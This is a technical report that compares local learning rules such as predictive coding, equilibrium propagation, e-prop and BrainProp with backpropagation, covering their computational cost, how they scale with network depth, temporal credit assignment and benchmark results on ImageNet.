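Standard predictive coding matches backpropagation only if the hidden activities end up almost where they started. Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that this happens when the output error has much less weight than the hidden-layer errors. If the example network weights the output error by 1/100, A moves by less than 0.01 instead of 0.17, and the alignment angle falls almost to zero. But the hidden errors also become very small, so the learning rate has to rise to compensate. Zahid and colleagues consider this scaling biologically unrealistic and warn that it could be numerically unstable.

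Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, obtained exact gradients for any program made of differentiable steps, including programs that branch. They relied on the *fixed-prediction assumption*, under which each neuron must store its prediction and slope from the forward pass and keep using them while its activity changes. Once the network settles, the errors obey the same recursion as in backpropagation. Zahid and colleagues show that under this assumption the activities no longer follow the gradient of the energy, so the method loses its original justification as a way to infer the causes of sensory input.

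The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) notes that the first update step agrees with backpropagation even without stored predictions. When an error first reaches a layer, that layer and the ones below it still have their forward-pass activities. An algorithm called *zero-divergence inference learning* exploits this by using a step size of exactly 1 and changing each layer's weights only when the error first arrives, so a brain would need a separate timing signal for every layer. Zahid and colleagues traced the algorithm's operations and found that the useful ones are the same as backpropagation's. The algorithm also adds each error to the layer's forward activity and then subtracts that activity again, and layers that have already learned keep computing needlessly.

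According to Zahid and colleagues, Rosenbaum showed in 2022 that fixed-prediction networks also carry out the same algorithm as backpropagation when the step size is 1. So predictive coding can compute an exact gradient as quickly as backpropagation, but only when it carries out the same algorithm.

### Counting the work and the time

A settling step uses each weight twice, once to send an error back and once to recompute a prediction. With the initial forward pass and the final weight update, *T* settling steps take 2*T* + 2 multiplications per weight, compared with about 3 for backpropagation. The number of layers affects this ratio only indirectly, because deeper networks need more steps.

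Settling may take less time than the amount of work suggests, because all the layers can take a step at once. But an error moves only one layer per step. Zahid and colleagues proved that in a chain of *L* layers, the error in layer ℓ stays at zero until step *L* − ℓ. A network therefore needs about *L* steps before its first layer can learn anything.

The table applies this to a 20-layer network. The last column assumes a settling step takes as long as sending an error back through one layer.

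| Settling steps | Multiplications per weight | Work, relative to backpropagation | Time to propagate errors, relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 14 times | 1 |
| 100 | 202 | 67 times | 5 times |
| 200 | 402 | 134 times | 10 times |

With 20 settling steps, predictive coding takes as long as backpropagation but does 14 times as much computation. With 100 steps, it is five times slower, or three times slower counting the forward pass that both methods need.

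Whether 20 steps are enough depends on the step size, γ. If each layer passes errors on at full strength and the predictions stay fixed, an error advances by an average of γ layers per step. With γ = 0.2, about half of the error's final value has crossed 20 layers after 100 steps, and about 96% after 140. Zahid and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on MNIST. Once there were fewer steps than layers, the match with backpropagation's updates fell sharply, and accuracy also fell. With step sizes below 1, the match was incomplete even with more steps than layers.

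Settling compares even worse with backpropagation when some layers take longer than others. Suppose sending an error back takes 1 millisecond in each of 19 layers and 10 milliseconds in the twentieth. Backpropagation goes through each layer once, which takes 29 milliseconds. If the layers settle in step, each step takes as long as the slowest layer, so 20 steps take 200 milliseconds. Zahid and colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that the versions they studied cannot beat backpropagation, however many processors are available.

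Measurements agree with these estimates. Millidge and colleagues needed 100 to 200 steps per update and reported using roughly 100 times as much computation as backpropagation. Their convolutional networks did as well on SVHN and CIFAR as networks trained with backpropagation, and so did their recurrent networks on sequences of text. They argued that the count is misleading for brains, whose neurons all work at once. Working in parallel does save time, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, and on a digital chip each operation takes energy even when many run at once.

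Later software was considerably faster. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) timed one pass through the training data on the same chip. A small fully connected network took 1.9 seconds with predictive coding and 1.8 with backpropagation. For VGG-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, predictive coding took 54.6 seconds and backpropagation took 7.6, a factor of about seven. Small networks leave much of a chip idle, so extra operations can add little time. The software still ran the layers one after another, so better parallel code could reduce the difference. Pinchetti and colleagues also quote a published time of about 110 seconds for equilibrium propagation on a five-layer network, which took 1.6 seconds with backpropagation in their own tests. They caution that the equilibrium propagation program was written to simulate analog circuits, not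 to run efficiently on the chip.

Changing the weights earlier is another way to save time. *A Stable, Fast, and Fully Automatic Learning Algorithm for Predictive Coding Networks* (Salvatori, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced *incremental predictive coding*, which updates the weights at every settling step. A brain's synapses would then need no signal that settling had finished. Each step takes about 3 multiplications per weight, the same as a full backpropagation update. If the network spends 20 steps on an example, it does 20 times the work of one backpropagation update and makes 20 small updates. These help less than 20 backpropagation updates on different examples, because they all use the same example and the early ones happen before the error has reached the lower layers.

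### Accuracy and depth

Pinchetti and colleagues also ran the first broad comparison of predictive coding methods on common tasks. They tested the standard and incremental versions, and versions that use the nudge from equilibrium propagation. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best predictive coding method and of the better of two versions of backpropagation. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

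| Network | CIFAR-10, predictive coding | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet, predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| VGG-7 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| VGG-9 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4 | 93.2 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

With five layers, predictive coding matched backpropagation or did slightly better. Adding layers helped backpropagation but hurt predictive coding, which fell 42 points behind on Tiny ImageNet in the 18-layer network. The comparison gives predictive coding an advantage because its scores are the best of six methods. One of these, the incremental version, was the best method on MNIST but reached only 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-7.

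Pinchetti and colleagues traced part of the problem to how energy spreads between layers. All the error starts in the last layer, and with small steps little of it reaches the first. In a three-layer network with a step size of 0.01, the first hidden layer ended up with about a millionth of the last layer's energy. A step size of 1 spread the energy evenly but made accuracy much worse, so networks learned best with small steps even though these left the early layers with almost no signal. This shortage grows exponentially with depth.

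Depth alone no longer prevents training. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) rescaled the contributions of the layers and reliably trained networks of up to 128 layers with little tuning. They used simple tasks, MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST, and resolved only some of the instabilities they had identified. Extra depth also adds computation, because an error needs at least 127 steps to reach the first layer in a chain of 128. By the count above, 127 steps take about 85 times the work of backpropagation.

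*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the best result on a hard task. They treated a ten-layer predictive coding network as a system with an energy and trained it with equilibrium propagation's centred nudge. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the right category was missing from the network's five best guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Earlier work had scaled equilibrium propagation only to ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and predictive coding only to Tiny ImageNet.

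The nudge seems to explain much of the difference. Standard predictive coding fixes the output at the right answer, while a milder version moves the output part of the way there and holds it. Kerjan and colleagues note that the updates from holding the output do not generally follow the gradient of any objective, even when the movement is tiny. In their five-layer networks, holding the output worked about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on the shrunken ImageNet pictures.

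The centred scheme settles twice for each example, which roughly doubles the computation. Kerjan and colleagues found that choosing the direction of the nudge at random for each example remained competitive on full-size ImageNet. That version settles only once and needs no memory of another state, so it would suit a brain better. But both versions use the forward weights in reverse, so the result does not show that a network could learn this well if it also had to learn its return connections.

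Kerjan and colleagues cautiously conclude that the physical systems others have simulated with equilibrium propagation may have limited larger experiments, rather than equilibrium propagation itself. Those systems may be worse at the tasks than ordinary networks.

### Letting physics do the settling

The counts so far are for a computer that calculates each settling step. A physical system can settle without calculating anything. When an engineer fixes the voltages at the edges of a network of resistors, the voltages inside quickly reach the pattern that produces the least heat. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of such devices, including networks of oscillators and optical systems, that can solve a problem built into their connections as they naturally relax. Scellier and Bengio expected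 equilibrium propagation to be impractical on digital chips but very efficient on analog circuits. A resistor also conducts equally well in both directions, so a resistor network automatically has the symmetry that the method needs.

This reply removes most of the computation from the count, because a device that settled in a microsecond would not have to execute the 100 steps that a digital simulation might need. The device still uses power while it settles, so its energy use depends on how long settling takes, and each example needs at least two settled states. Whether it uses less energy than a digital chip running backpropagation has to be measured, and existing devices are too small to answer the question. Kerjan and colleagues list demonstrations with resistors, memristors (resistors whose resistance can change), elastic networks and a commercial machine for optimisation problems, all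 at very small scale.

No one has found a system that both settles by itself and learns hard tasks well. The predictive coding network that succeeded on ImageNet ran on ordinary graphics chips, and Kerjan and colleagues say it remains unclear whether hardware could carry out its settling efficiently. Systems that settle naturally, such as resistor networks, have not come close to that result.

Noise is also a problem, because the gradient comes from a small difference between two states. In the single-connection example, a nudge of 0.1 moved the output from 1.5 to 1.455. If a device misreads one of these values by 1%, the update is wrong by about a third. With a nudge of 0.01, the same misreading would be three times as large as the change in output. A weak nudge makes the method exact in theory, but a noisy device or brain needs a strong nudge or must average over many examples.

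In *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation*, Oh (2026) claims an advantage for digital hardware too. The proposed chip has a separate processor for every neuron. Each processor stores its neuron's weights, has its own arithmetic unit and connects by dedicated wires to every neuron it communicates with. In layers of 1,000 neurons, each processor needs about 1,000 cycles to add up its inputs and another 1,000 to add up the returning errors. All the processors work at once, so one step takes about 2,000 cycles, whereas handling the million connections between two layers one at a time would take a million.

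That comparison is with serial processing, but large networks are trained on parallel hardware such as graphics chips, which perform thousands of multiplications at once. Backpropagation could also run on one processor per neuron. In a network of 20 such layers, it would then need about 1,000 cycles per layer in each direction, or 40,000 in all. Predictive coding needs about 20 steps of 2,000 cycles, also 40,000, before an error reaches the first layer. With equal hardware, predictive coding can therefore at best match backpropagation, as the proof by Zahid and colleagues implies.

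The claim has other weaknesses. The chip uses incremental predictive coding, which does not compute exact gradients, and the speed figure is for a single step, not for a settled network. Oh tested learning only in a software model, on five small curve-fitting problems, and measured the error on the training points. A small network passed the standard checks on its chip layout, but Oh acknowledges that larger ones still need testing. Dedicated wiring would also be hard to scale, because each neuron in layers of 1,000 would need about 4,000 connections. The design does avoid moving weights between memory and processor, which could save a lot of energy, but that benefit comes from where the memory is placed and does not depend on predictive coding.

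### How much settling fits into a cortical response?

Neurons are physical systems too, so the brain may also get its settling from physics. They are slow, however, and the visual cortex responds to a new image within about 100 to 200 milliseconds. N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks*, give the equation that connects simulated steps to real time:

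$$\tau\,\frac{dh_\ell}{dt} = -\left[\varepsilon_\ell - W_{\ell+1}^{T}(\phi'_{\ell+1}\odot\varepsilon_{\ell+1})\right]$$

in slightly simplified form. The *membrane time constant* τ measures how quickly a neuron's voltage responds to its input. A simulated step of size γ covers γτ of real time, so the number of steps in a simulation says little by itself. A hundred steps of size 0.1 cover ten time constants.

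Neuroscientists commonly put τ at about 10 to 20 milliseconds for cortical neurons, so the response lasts between 5 and 20 time constants. If each layer passes errors on at full strength, an error crosses about one layer per time constant, so it could cross 5 to 20 layers during the response. That is probably enough for the main stages of the visual system, but not for a network with 100 layers. The initial forward response and delays in axons and synapses use up part of the time. Strong connections speed up settling. The activities in the small example network would settle six times as fast as a neuron on its own.

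A more basic difficulty is that the cortex may not settle to a low-energy state at all. Montanari and colleagues note that the energy function of a Hopfield network depends on symmetric weights, which a mixture of excitatory and inhibitory neurons cannot have. When an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, their weights must have opposite signs. A mixed network can still settle under certain conditions, but it may have no energy function to minimise, in which case Scellier and Bengio's proof would not apply.

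The brain's firing rates are also too low for it to settle the way a digital chip simulates settling. A synapse that sent a new signal at each of 100 steps within 200 milliseconds would fire 500 times a second. Cotra estimated about once a second, so most synapses don't fire during a response. Any settling must rely on continuous voltage changes and on averages over many neurons. N'dri and colleagues describe models in which the errors exist only as voltages inside neurons, so a neuron fires only when doing so corrects a prediction.

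These limits suggest roughly how much settling could lower *k*, the ratio of the brain's learning per operation to the machine's. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already covers all the signals that synapses carry, so settling would use part of that computation rather than add to it. If each time constant involved as much synaptic activity as a full settling step, settling for 5 to 20 time constants would take 4 to 14 times as much work as a backpropagation update. This would lower *k* by the same factor, even if the brain obtained a perfect gradient. The true factor could be smaller, because settling may also help the brain interpret ambiguous images, and then only part of the work would count as learning. Sparse firing could reduce it further, though N'dri and colleagues say researchers still disagree about whether predictive coding saves energy.

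## Can local rules assign credit across time or from reward alone?

Local rules can assign credit across a delay of a second or more if something inside the neuron changes slowly enough to last through the delay. They can also learn from reward alone, but far more slowly than when given the correct answers.

### Why time makes the problem harder

In the networks described so far, the error arrived just after the activity that caused it. A tennis player who hits the ball into the net may have misplaced a foot a second earlier, and by the time the ball lands, the neurons responsible are doing something else. Al Mubasher and Awad call the problem of linking an error to earlier activity *temporal* credit assignment, and distinguish it from *spatial* credit assignment, which divides the blame among connections at a single moment. According to *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*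 (2023), most theories of how synapses should change deal only with the spatial kind.

Temporal credit matters most in *recurrent* networks, whose neurons form loops, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next. Engineers usually train these networks with *backpropagation through time* (BPTT), which treats each time step as a layer. A network that runs for 1,000 steps becomes a 1,000-layer network with the same weights in every layer, and the backward pass runs from the last step to the first. BPTT still takes about as much computation as three forward passes, but the computer has to store every neuron's activity at every step. For 1,000 neurons over ten seconds, in one-millisecond steps, that is ten million numbers. A brain using BPTT would have to keep such a record and run through it in reverse, and Al Mubasher and Awad see no sign that brains do this.

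A learner can avoid the backward run by keeping a running record of past input. Suppose a neuron keeps 90% of its state from one step to the next and adds its input multiplied by a weight of 2. An input of 1 arrives once. Ten steps later, the state has decayed to 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.70. If the right answer was 1, the error is −0.30. BPTT carries this error back through the ten steps, multiplying by 0.9 each time, and gets a gradient of about −0.11. The synapse can instead keep a record that shrinks by 10% at each step and grows by any new input. After ten steps the record is 0.35, and multiplying it by the error gives the same gradient.

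*Real-time recurrent learning*, or RTRL, does this for a whole network and also gives the exact gradient. But because of the loops, each weight can affect every neuron, so the network needs a separate record for each pair of a neuron and a weight. With *n* fully connected neurons, there are *n*² weights and *n*³ records. Updating one record means combining the records of all *n* neurons that feed into that neuron, so each time step takes about *n*⁴ operations. For 1,000 neurons, this is a billion records and a trillion operations per step, a million times the work of running the network. Engineers have rarely used RTRL for this reason, according to *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec, Scherr and colleagues, 2020). In a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and 10¹¹ neurons, each synapse would have to keep 10¹¹ records.

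### Eligibility traces

A synapse could plausibly keep one or two records. Neuroscientists call such a record an *eligibility trace*. When the two neurons joined by a synapse are active in the right order, the synapse becomes eligible for change, and its eligibility then fades. If a further signal arrives before the trace has gone, the synapse changes in proportion to both:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, M(t)\, e(t)$$

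where *e* is the trace and *M* the later signal. This is a *three-factor rule*, because the change depends on the activity of the two neurons and on a third signal from elsewhere. Bellec and colleagues list calcium ions and an enzyme called CaMKII among the molecules that could hold the trace, and dopamine among the possible third signals.

*An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* simulates one way a songbird could assign credit from a delayed reward. A neuron in the model receives input from two brain areas, one that marks the current moment in the song and one that adds random variation to the singing. The timing inputs arrive on small spines, and the variation inputs arrive on the branch that carries the spines. If the variation input follows the timing input by about 15 milliseconds, calcium enters the spine and starts a trace. Dopamine arrives later if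 the variation improved the song. The trace records which variation the bird tried and when, so the dopamine only has to signal that something went better than expected.

However, a simple trace of recent activity makes every synapse that was active in the past second eligible for change, whether or not it contributed to the result. Better learning requires a more informative trace, a more informative third signal, or both.

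### How e-prop divides the gradient

Bellec and colleagues worked out what the trace and the signal should contain if the aim is to follow the gradient. They call their rule *e-prop*, short for eligibility propagation. It starts from an exact statement about recurrent networks:

$$\frac{dE}{dW_{ji}} = \sum_t L_j^t\, e_{ji}^t$$

Here $W_{ji}$ is the weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. The trace $e_{ji}^t$ measures how much the weight has affected neuron *j*'s firing at time *t*, counting only effects that stayed inside neuron *j*. The learning signal $L_j^t$ measures how much that firing affects the error, now or later. The method uses an artificial slope for the spikes, as backpropagation does with on-off neurons.

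The synapse can compute its trace as it goes. In a simple neuron, the trace is the recent input through the synapse multiplied by a factor that is largest when the neuron is close to firing. The trace fades in about 20 milliseconds, the neuron's membrane time constant.

Many real neurons also *adapt*: each spike makes the next one harder to trigger, and the effect wears off slowly. Their synapses get a second, slower trace, which in a slightly simplified form is

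$$a^{t+1} = \rho\, a^t + \psi^t\, \bar z^{\,t-1}, \qquad e^t = \psi^t\left(\bar z^{\,t-1} - \beta\, a^t\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the recent input, ψ the closeness to firing, β the strength of adaptation, and ρ the fraction of the slow trace that survives each millisecond. The slow trace has a minus sign because earlier input made the neuron fire, which left it less ready to fire now. With ρ at 0.9995, the highest value Bellec and colleagues typically used, the trace lasts about two seconds.

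The ideal learning signal is the part a brain cannot compute in time, because a spike can affect other neurons, which affect the error later. E-prop therefore drops every term in which a spike influences the error through the later firing of other neurons. What remains is the spike's direct effect on the output:

$$L_j^t \approx \sum_k B_{jk}\,(y_k^t - y_k^{*,t})$$

where $y_k$ is an output, $y_k^*$ is the right answer and $B_{jk}$ is a feedback weight. These feedback weights raise the weight transport problem again, and Bellec and colleagues tried three solutions to it. *Symmetric* e-prop copies the output weights, *random* e-prop uses fixed random ones as in feedback alignment, and *adaptive* e-prop lets them learn by a rule like Kolen and Pollack's.

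The terms e-prop leaves out can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a spike in neuron A immediately raises the output by 1 but also excites neuron B, which lowers the output by 3 a moment later. If the output is too high by 1 at both times, the exact gradient for A's spike is 1 − 3 = −2, so A should fire more. E-prop counts only the direct effect, so it gets +1 and makes A fire less.

Accepting this loss lets e-prop use very little memory and computation. The table compares the three methods for 1,000 fully connected neurons over 10,000 time steps, leaving out small constant factors.

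| Method | Numbers to remember | Operations per time step | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPTT | 10⁷, growing with duration | 10⁶ | exact |
| RTRL | 10⁹ | 10¹² | exact |
| E-prop | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | some terms missing |

E-prop's low memory use also appeals to chip designers. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* describes an implementation on a chip modelled loosely on the brain. But on an ordinary computer with enough memory, e-prop doesn't use far fewer operations than BPTT, so it has to follow the gradient closely to learn as much per operation.

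### How well e-prop learns

Bellec and colleagues first tested e-prop on TIMIT, a collection of sentences recorded from 630 American speakers. Their networks had to identify which of 61 speech sounds was present in each 10-millisecond slice, or write out the sequence of sounds in a whole sentence. E-prop came close to BPTT on both tasks, with all three kinds of feedback.

A harder test of learning across a delay copied an experiment with rodents. The animal runs down a virtual corridor, sees several cues on the left and right, and at the end must turn toward the side that had more. In the simulation, each trial lasted 2,250 milliseconds. The cues came in the first 1,050 milliseconds, and the learning signal was zero until the last 150. E-prop learned the task but took somewhat longer than BPTT.

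It succeeded because of the adapting neurons. Over a gap of 1,050 milliseconds, a trace that fades in 20 milliseconds shrinks by a factor of about 10²³, while one that fades in two seconds keeps 59% of its strength. Even BPTT failed in a network without adapting neurons, so on this task having them mattered more than having an exact gradient. Bellec and colleagues cite a database in which adapting neurons make up about 20% of neurons in the mouse visual cortex and 40% in the human frontal lobe, and experiments in which adaptation lasted up to 20 seconds.

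When extra layers separated the recurrent network from the output, so that all its influence on the output had to pass through other neurons, BPTT still learned the corridor task but symmetric e-prop did not. This failure matters more than the near-match on TIMIT because the cortex has many stages of processing between most neurons and any action.

Traces of this kind are too short to span delays of minutes or hours. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) suggests that memory could turn credit assignment across time into credit assignment across space. Someone who feels ill in the evening can remember lunch, so that the memory of the meal is active in the brain at the same time as the feeling of illness. This leaves open how the brain picks the right memory. *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) treats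 as unsolved whether brains assign credit across time at all or work around the problem.

### Putting back some of the missing terms

Later rules are meant to recover part of the credit that passes between neurons. MDGL (2021) adds chemical signals that neurons send to their neighbours, so a neuron can learn something about its effect on the error through the cells around it. *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in which error information spreads through the network like a chemical released into the surrounding tissue. Neurons without a direct feedback connection learn from the local concentration. In networks with sparse feedback, this rule improved on e-prop in three benchmark tasks. Such a method probably works best when nearby neurons do similar jobs, since they all receive much the same signal.

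Ellenberger and colleagues took a different approach in a 2025 theory called generalised latent equilibrium. If a neuron smooths its input over time, its exact error signal is a smoothed version of *future* errors, which it cannot know. The theory relies on the ability of real neurons to respond to how fast their input is changing as well as to its level, which lets them run slightly ahead of it. In the simplest case, the neuron replaces the future errors with an extrapolation,

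$$\text{error now} + \tau \times \text{rate of change of the error},$$

where τ is its time constant. For an error that rises and falls rhythmically, this has exactly the right timing but the wrong size. With a τ of 100 milliseconds, the signal is about 40% too large if the error varies once a second, and 40 times too large if it varies ten times a second. Extrapolation also needs a trend to follow, so it suits continuous tasks such as tracking a sound or a movement better than a verdict that arrives after a second of silence.

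### Solutions that generalise less well

*Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared BPTT with three local rules: symmetric e-prop, MDGL and the random-feedback rule RFLO. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits presented as a sequence, generating a pattern, and judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. All four rules reached mostly similar training accuracy, but the local rules had a larger and more variable gap between that accuracy and their accuracy on new examples.

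Liu and colleagues trace this to the shape of the error surface. Learning can end in a wide valley, where a small change in the weights hardly matters, or in a narrow one, where it matters a lot. Solutions in wide valleys tend to work better on new data. A learner that takes long steps along the gradient cannot settle in a narrow valley, because it keeps stepping over the bottom. Write the local rule's update as

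$$\hat g = \rho\, g + e$$

where *g* is the exact gradient, *e* is a sideways error at right angles to it, and ρ (unrelated to the decay factor above) is the relative length of the step along the gradient. In a simplified case, Liu and colleagues proved that the limit on how sharply curved the final valley can be is 1/|ρ| times higher for the local rule at the same learning rate. With ρ at 0.1, it could settle in a valley ten times as sharp.

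To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues shortened BPTT's steps to match e-prop's progress along the gradient. BPTT then ended up in similarly narrow valleys and generalised worse. Raising the local rule's learning rate to compensate also enlarges the sideways error, and when they tried to match BPTT's progress this way, the simulation soon overflowed numerically. Starting with a high rate and gradually lowering it may help. The researchers acknowledge that narrow valleys are only loosely linked to poor generalisation, so narrowness is probably only part of the explanation.

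Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of the computation lost. In their experiments ρ lay between 0.02 and 0.3, so at the same learning rate a local rule would need about 3 to 50 times as many steps to move equally far along the gradient. Each step takes roughly as many operations as a step of BPTT, so learning per operation would fall by a similar factor. The networks were small and the tasks simple, and a brain may use a better rule, but this reduction is much larger than the one for well-matched feedback in the image networks of earlier sections.

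Recordings don't yet show which kind of rule the brain uses. *Multiple temporal credit assignment rules achieve comparable neural data similarity* found that networks trained with approximate rules resembled neural data about as closely as those trained with BPTT.

### Learning from reward alone

In these tests, e-prop's learning signal was based on the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the learner finds out only how good its own choice was, which gives it much less information when there are many choices. Naming the right category out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Telling a random guesser "right" or "wrong" conveys about 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "wrong". It would take nearly 900 such answers to convey as much as one label. As with the random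 nudges in the second section, a single broadcast number also carries very little information about any one synapse.

Delayed reward makes this worse, but a learner can soften the delay by predicting its rewards. It keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come and learns from the *reward prediction error*

$$\delta^t = r^t + \gamma V^{t+1} - V^t$$

where *r* is the reward received and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a good move in a game raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, with no reward yet and γ equal to 1. The prediction error is 0.3, so the move earns credit at once instead of at the end of the game.

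Earlier three-factor rules multiplied this number by the eligibility trace alone, which gave very noisy estimates of the gradient. Reward-based e-prop first multiplies each trace by a learning signal specific to the neuron, which indicates how that neuron influenced the chosen action. With this rule, a single simulated player learned the Atari games Pong and Fishing Derby, seeing one frame at a time. In Fishing Derby it matched standard methods that train offline. Those methods typically replay stored experience or run many players in parallel. Bellec and colleagues instead kept learning stable by starting with short episodes and lengthening them.

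A brain could also limit where the broadcast changes synapses. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* simulates the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. Dopamine reaches the whole model, but a brief pause in another chemical, acetylcholine, allows synapses to change only in the channel that produced the action. The model learned better than the same group's earlier model without the pause.

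### Reward learning on ImageNet

*BrainProp* applies the same principle to deep networks. The network picks a category and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The prediction error δ is the reward minus the activity of the chosen output neuron. Meanwhile, a signal travels down from that neuron through feedback connections and marks the neurons that contributed to the choice. Each weight changes by an amount proportional to

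$$\delta \times \text{feedback to the receiving neuron} \times \text{activity arriving at the synapse}$$

if the receiving neuron was active, and stays the same otherwise.

So BrainProp does not learn from the reward number alone. The feedback works much like the backward pass in backpropagation, except that it starts from one output instead of all of them. In *Curriculum Design for Scalable Biologically Plausible Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte note that if the network tried every category once for the same image before changing its weights, the combined update would equal backpropagation's. They assume that feedback connections mirror the forward ones, and say that this match also emerges during learning.

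With 1,000 categories, the network spends most of its time unlearning wrong guesses. To reduce this problem, van den Berg and colleagues designed a *curriculum* that introduces the categories gradually. Training begins with images from one category. They add another once the network has correctly classified at least 75% of the last 25 examples of the newest category, or after 15 passes through the data if it hasn't. From the tenth category on, the newest makes up 30% of the images, and the previous one makes up 10% to protect it from being forgotten. Once all 1,000 categories are in use, the network trains on the full set of 1.2 million images, with every category equally likely.

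The network had seven convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the ImageNet photographs were shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives average results on test images.

| Rule | Curriculum | Best guess correct (%) | Correct category in top five (%) | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainProp | no | 6.4 | 9.9 | 1,372 |
| BrainProp | yes | 30.2 | 48.8 | 478 |
| Backpropagation | no | 35.9 | 59.9 | 54 |
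| Backpropagation | yes | 43.4 | 67.8 | 83 |

Without the curriculum, BrainProp was also unreliable. Two of five networks became unstable almost immediately, and two others learned for more than a thousand passes before dropping to chance. With the curriculum, all of them learned. Most of the benefit came from introducing categories gradually, since networks without extra practice on the previous category still reached 29.9%, though they took 609 passes.

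The curriculum also helped backpropagation, so the gap is 13 percentage points when both rules use it, compared with six when only BrainProp does. BrainProp also needed nearly six times as many passes. This is only roughly the ratio of total computation, because a pass takes about the same computation under either rule but covers fewer images early in the curriculum. The curriculum also gives the learner help beyond reward, since someone who knows the categories has to sort the images and decide when to move on. The reward follows each guess immediately, so the experiment doesn't test the problem of delay that e-prop addresses.

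A brain could learn its visual features without trial and error. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest that a network could first learn the statistics of its images without labels, as the self-supervised rules in the fourth section do, and use reward only afterwards. The network would then need reward only to learn which response goes with each familiar kind of object, which requires much less information than building the whole visual system.

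## How far do the alternatives lag at scale, and is the comparison fair?

The best alternatives to backpropagation now come within about one percentage point of its accuracy on ImageNet, but nearly all of them do so by giving each neuron an error signal close to the exact one. Rules without such signals are tens of points behind. No one has shown that any alternative can train a large language model as well as backpropagation does. The tests in which brain-inspired rules beat backpropagation used small networks, and most did not count operations.

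### The largest tests so far

The table lists the hardest test researchers have tried with each kind of rule, and backpropagation's lead on that test in percentage points of accuracy. The entries for product feedback alignment (which sends errors back through a product of two matrices), forward-forward and dendritic localized learning come from the survey by Al Mubasher and Awad. The rest come from papers discussed in earlier sections.

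| Rule | Hardest test | Backpropagation's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random feedback | ImageNet, 50 layers | 76 |
| Sign-symmetry | ImageNet, 50 layers | 11 |
| Learned feedback (weight mirror, Kolen-Pollack) | ImageNet, 50 layers | 0.5 to 1 |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, 18 layers | 0.4 |
| Nonlinear DFA, three modules | ImageNet, small transformer | 7 |
| Targets that imitate backpropagation | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, 6 layers | 0.7 |
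| Greedy training in blocks | ImageNet, 11 layers | about 0 |
| Predictive coding with a centred nudge | ImageNet, 10 layers | 1 (five guesses allowed) |
| BrainProp, with curriculum | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 9 layers | 13 |
| Forward-forward | ImageNet | 50 |
| SoftHebb | ImageNet, 5 hidden layers | no matched test; 27% accuracy |
| Dendritic localized learning | CIFAR-100 and parts of ImageNet | small, according to the survey |
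| E-prop | Speech sounds, two Atari games | small |

Al Mubasher and Awad rate some rules lower than this and others higher. They found no result on full-size ImageNet for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, although Kerjan and colleagues have since published one that combines the two. They judge target propagation by the 2018 scaling test and leave out the later work by Ernoult and colleagues. But they put sign-symmetry within a few percent of backpropagation, which fits the tests by Xiao and colleagues but not the 11-point gap that Akrout and colleagues measured in a deeper network. They also cite the weight mirror's near match with backpropagation without mentioning that Kunin and colleagues had trouble reproducing it.

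Two of the survey's entries need caution. The survey compares the forward-forward network's 26.2% accuracy on ImageNet photographs with 76.2% for a ResNet-50 from a different paper, so the gap reflects differences in training recipe as well as learning rule. Dendritic localized learning, which uses signals inside a neuron's branches, looks competitive in the survey. But *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025), a paper from the same laboratory about a newer method, reports that dendritic localized learning generally performs poorly across benchmarks.

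The learning rule, rather than the use of brain-like neurons, seems to hold these methods back. The survey reports that QKFormer, a transformer whose neurons communicate in spikes, reached 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 65 million weights. Its designers trained it by backpropagation, using an artificial slope for the spikes.

Al Mubasher and Awad call a rule strictly local only if no error signal travels back through the network in any form. They would revise their conclusion if such a rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or on a GPT-style language model, with comparable training computation. This is a sensible test of strictly local rules, but the brain's learning rule need not be strictly local, because the cortex has many return connections that could carry errors.

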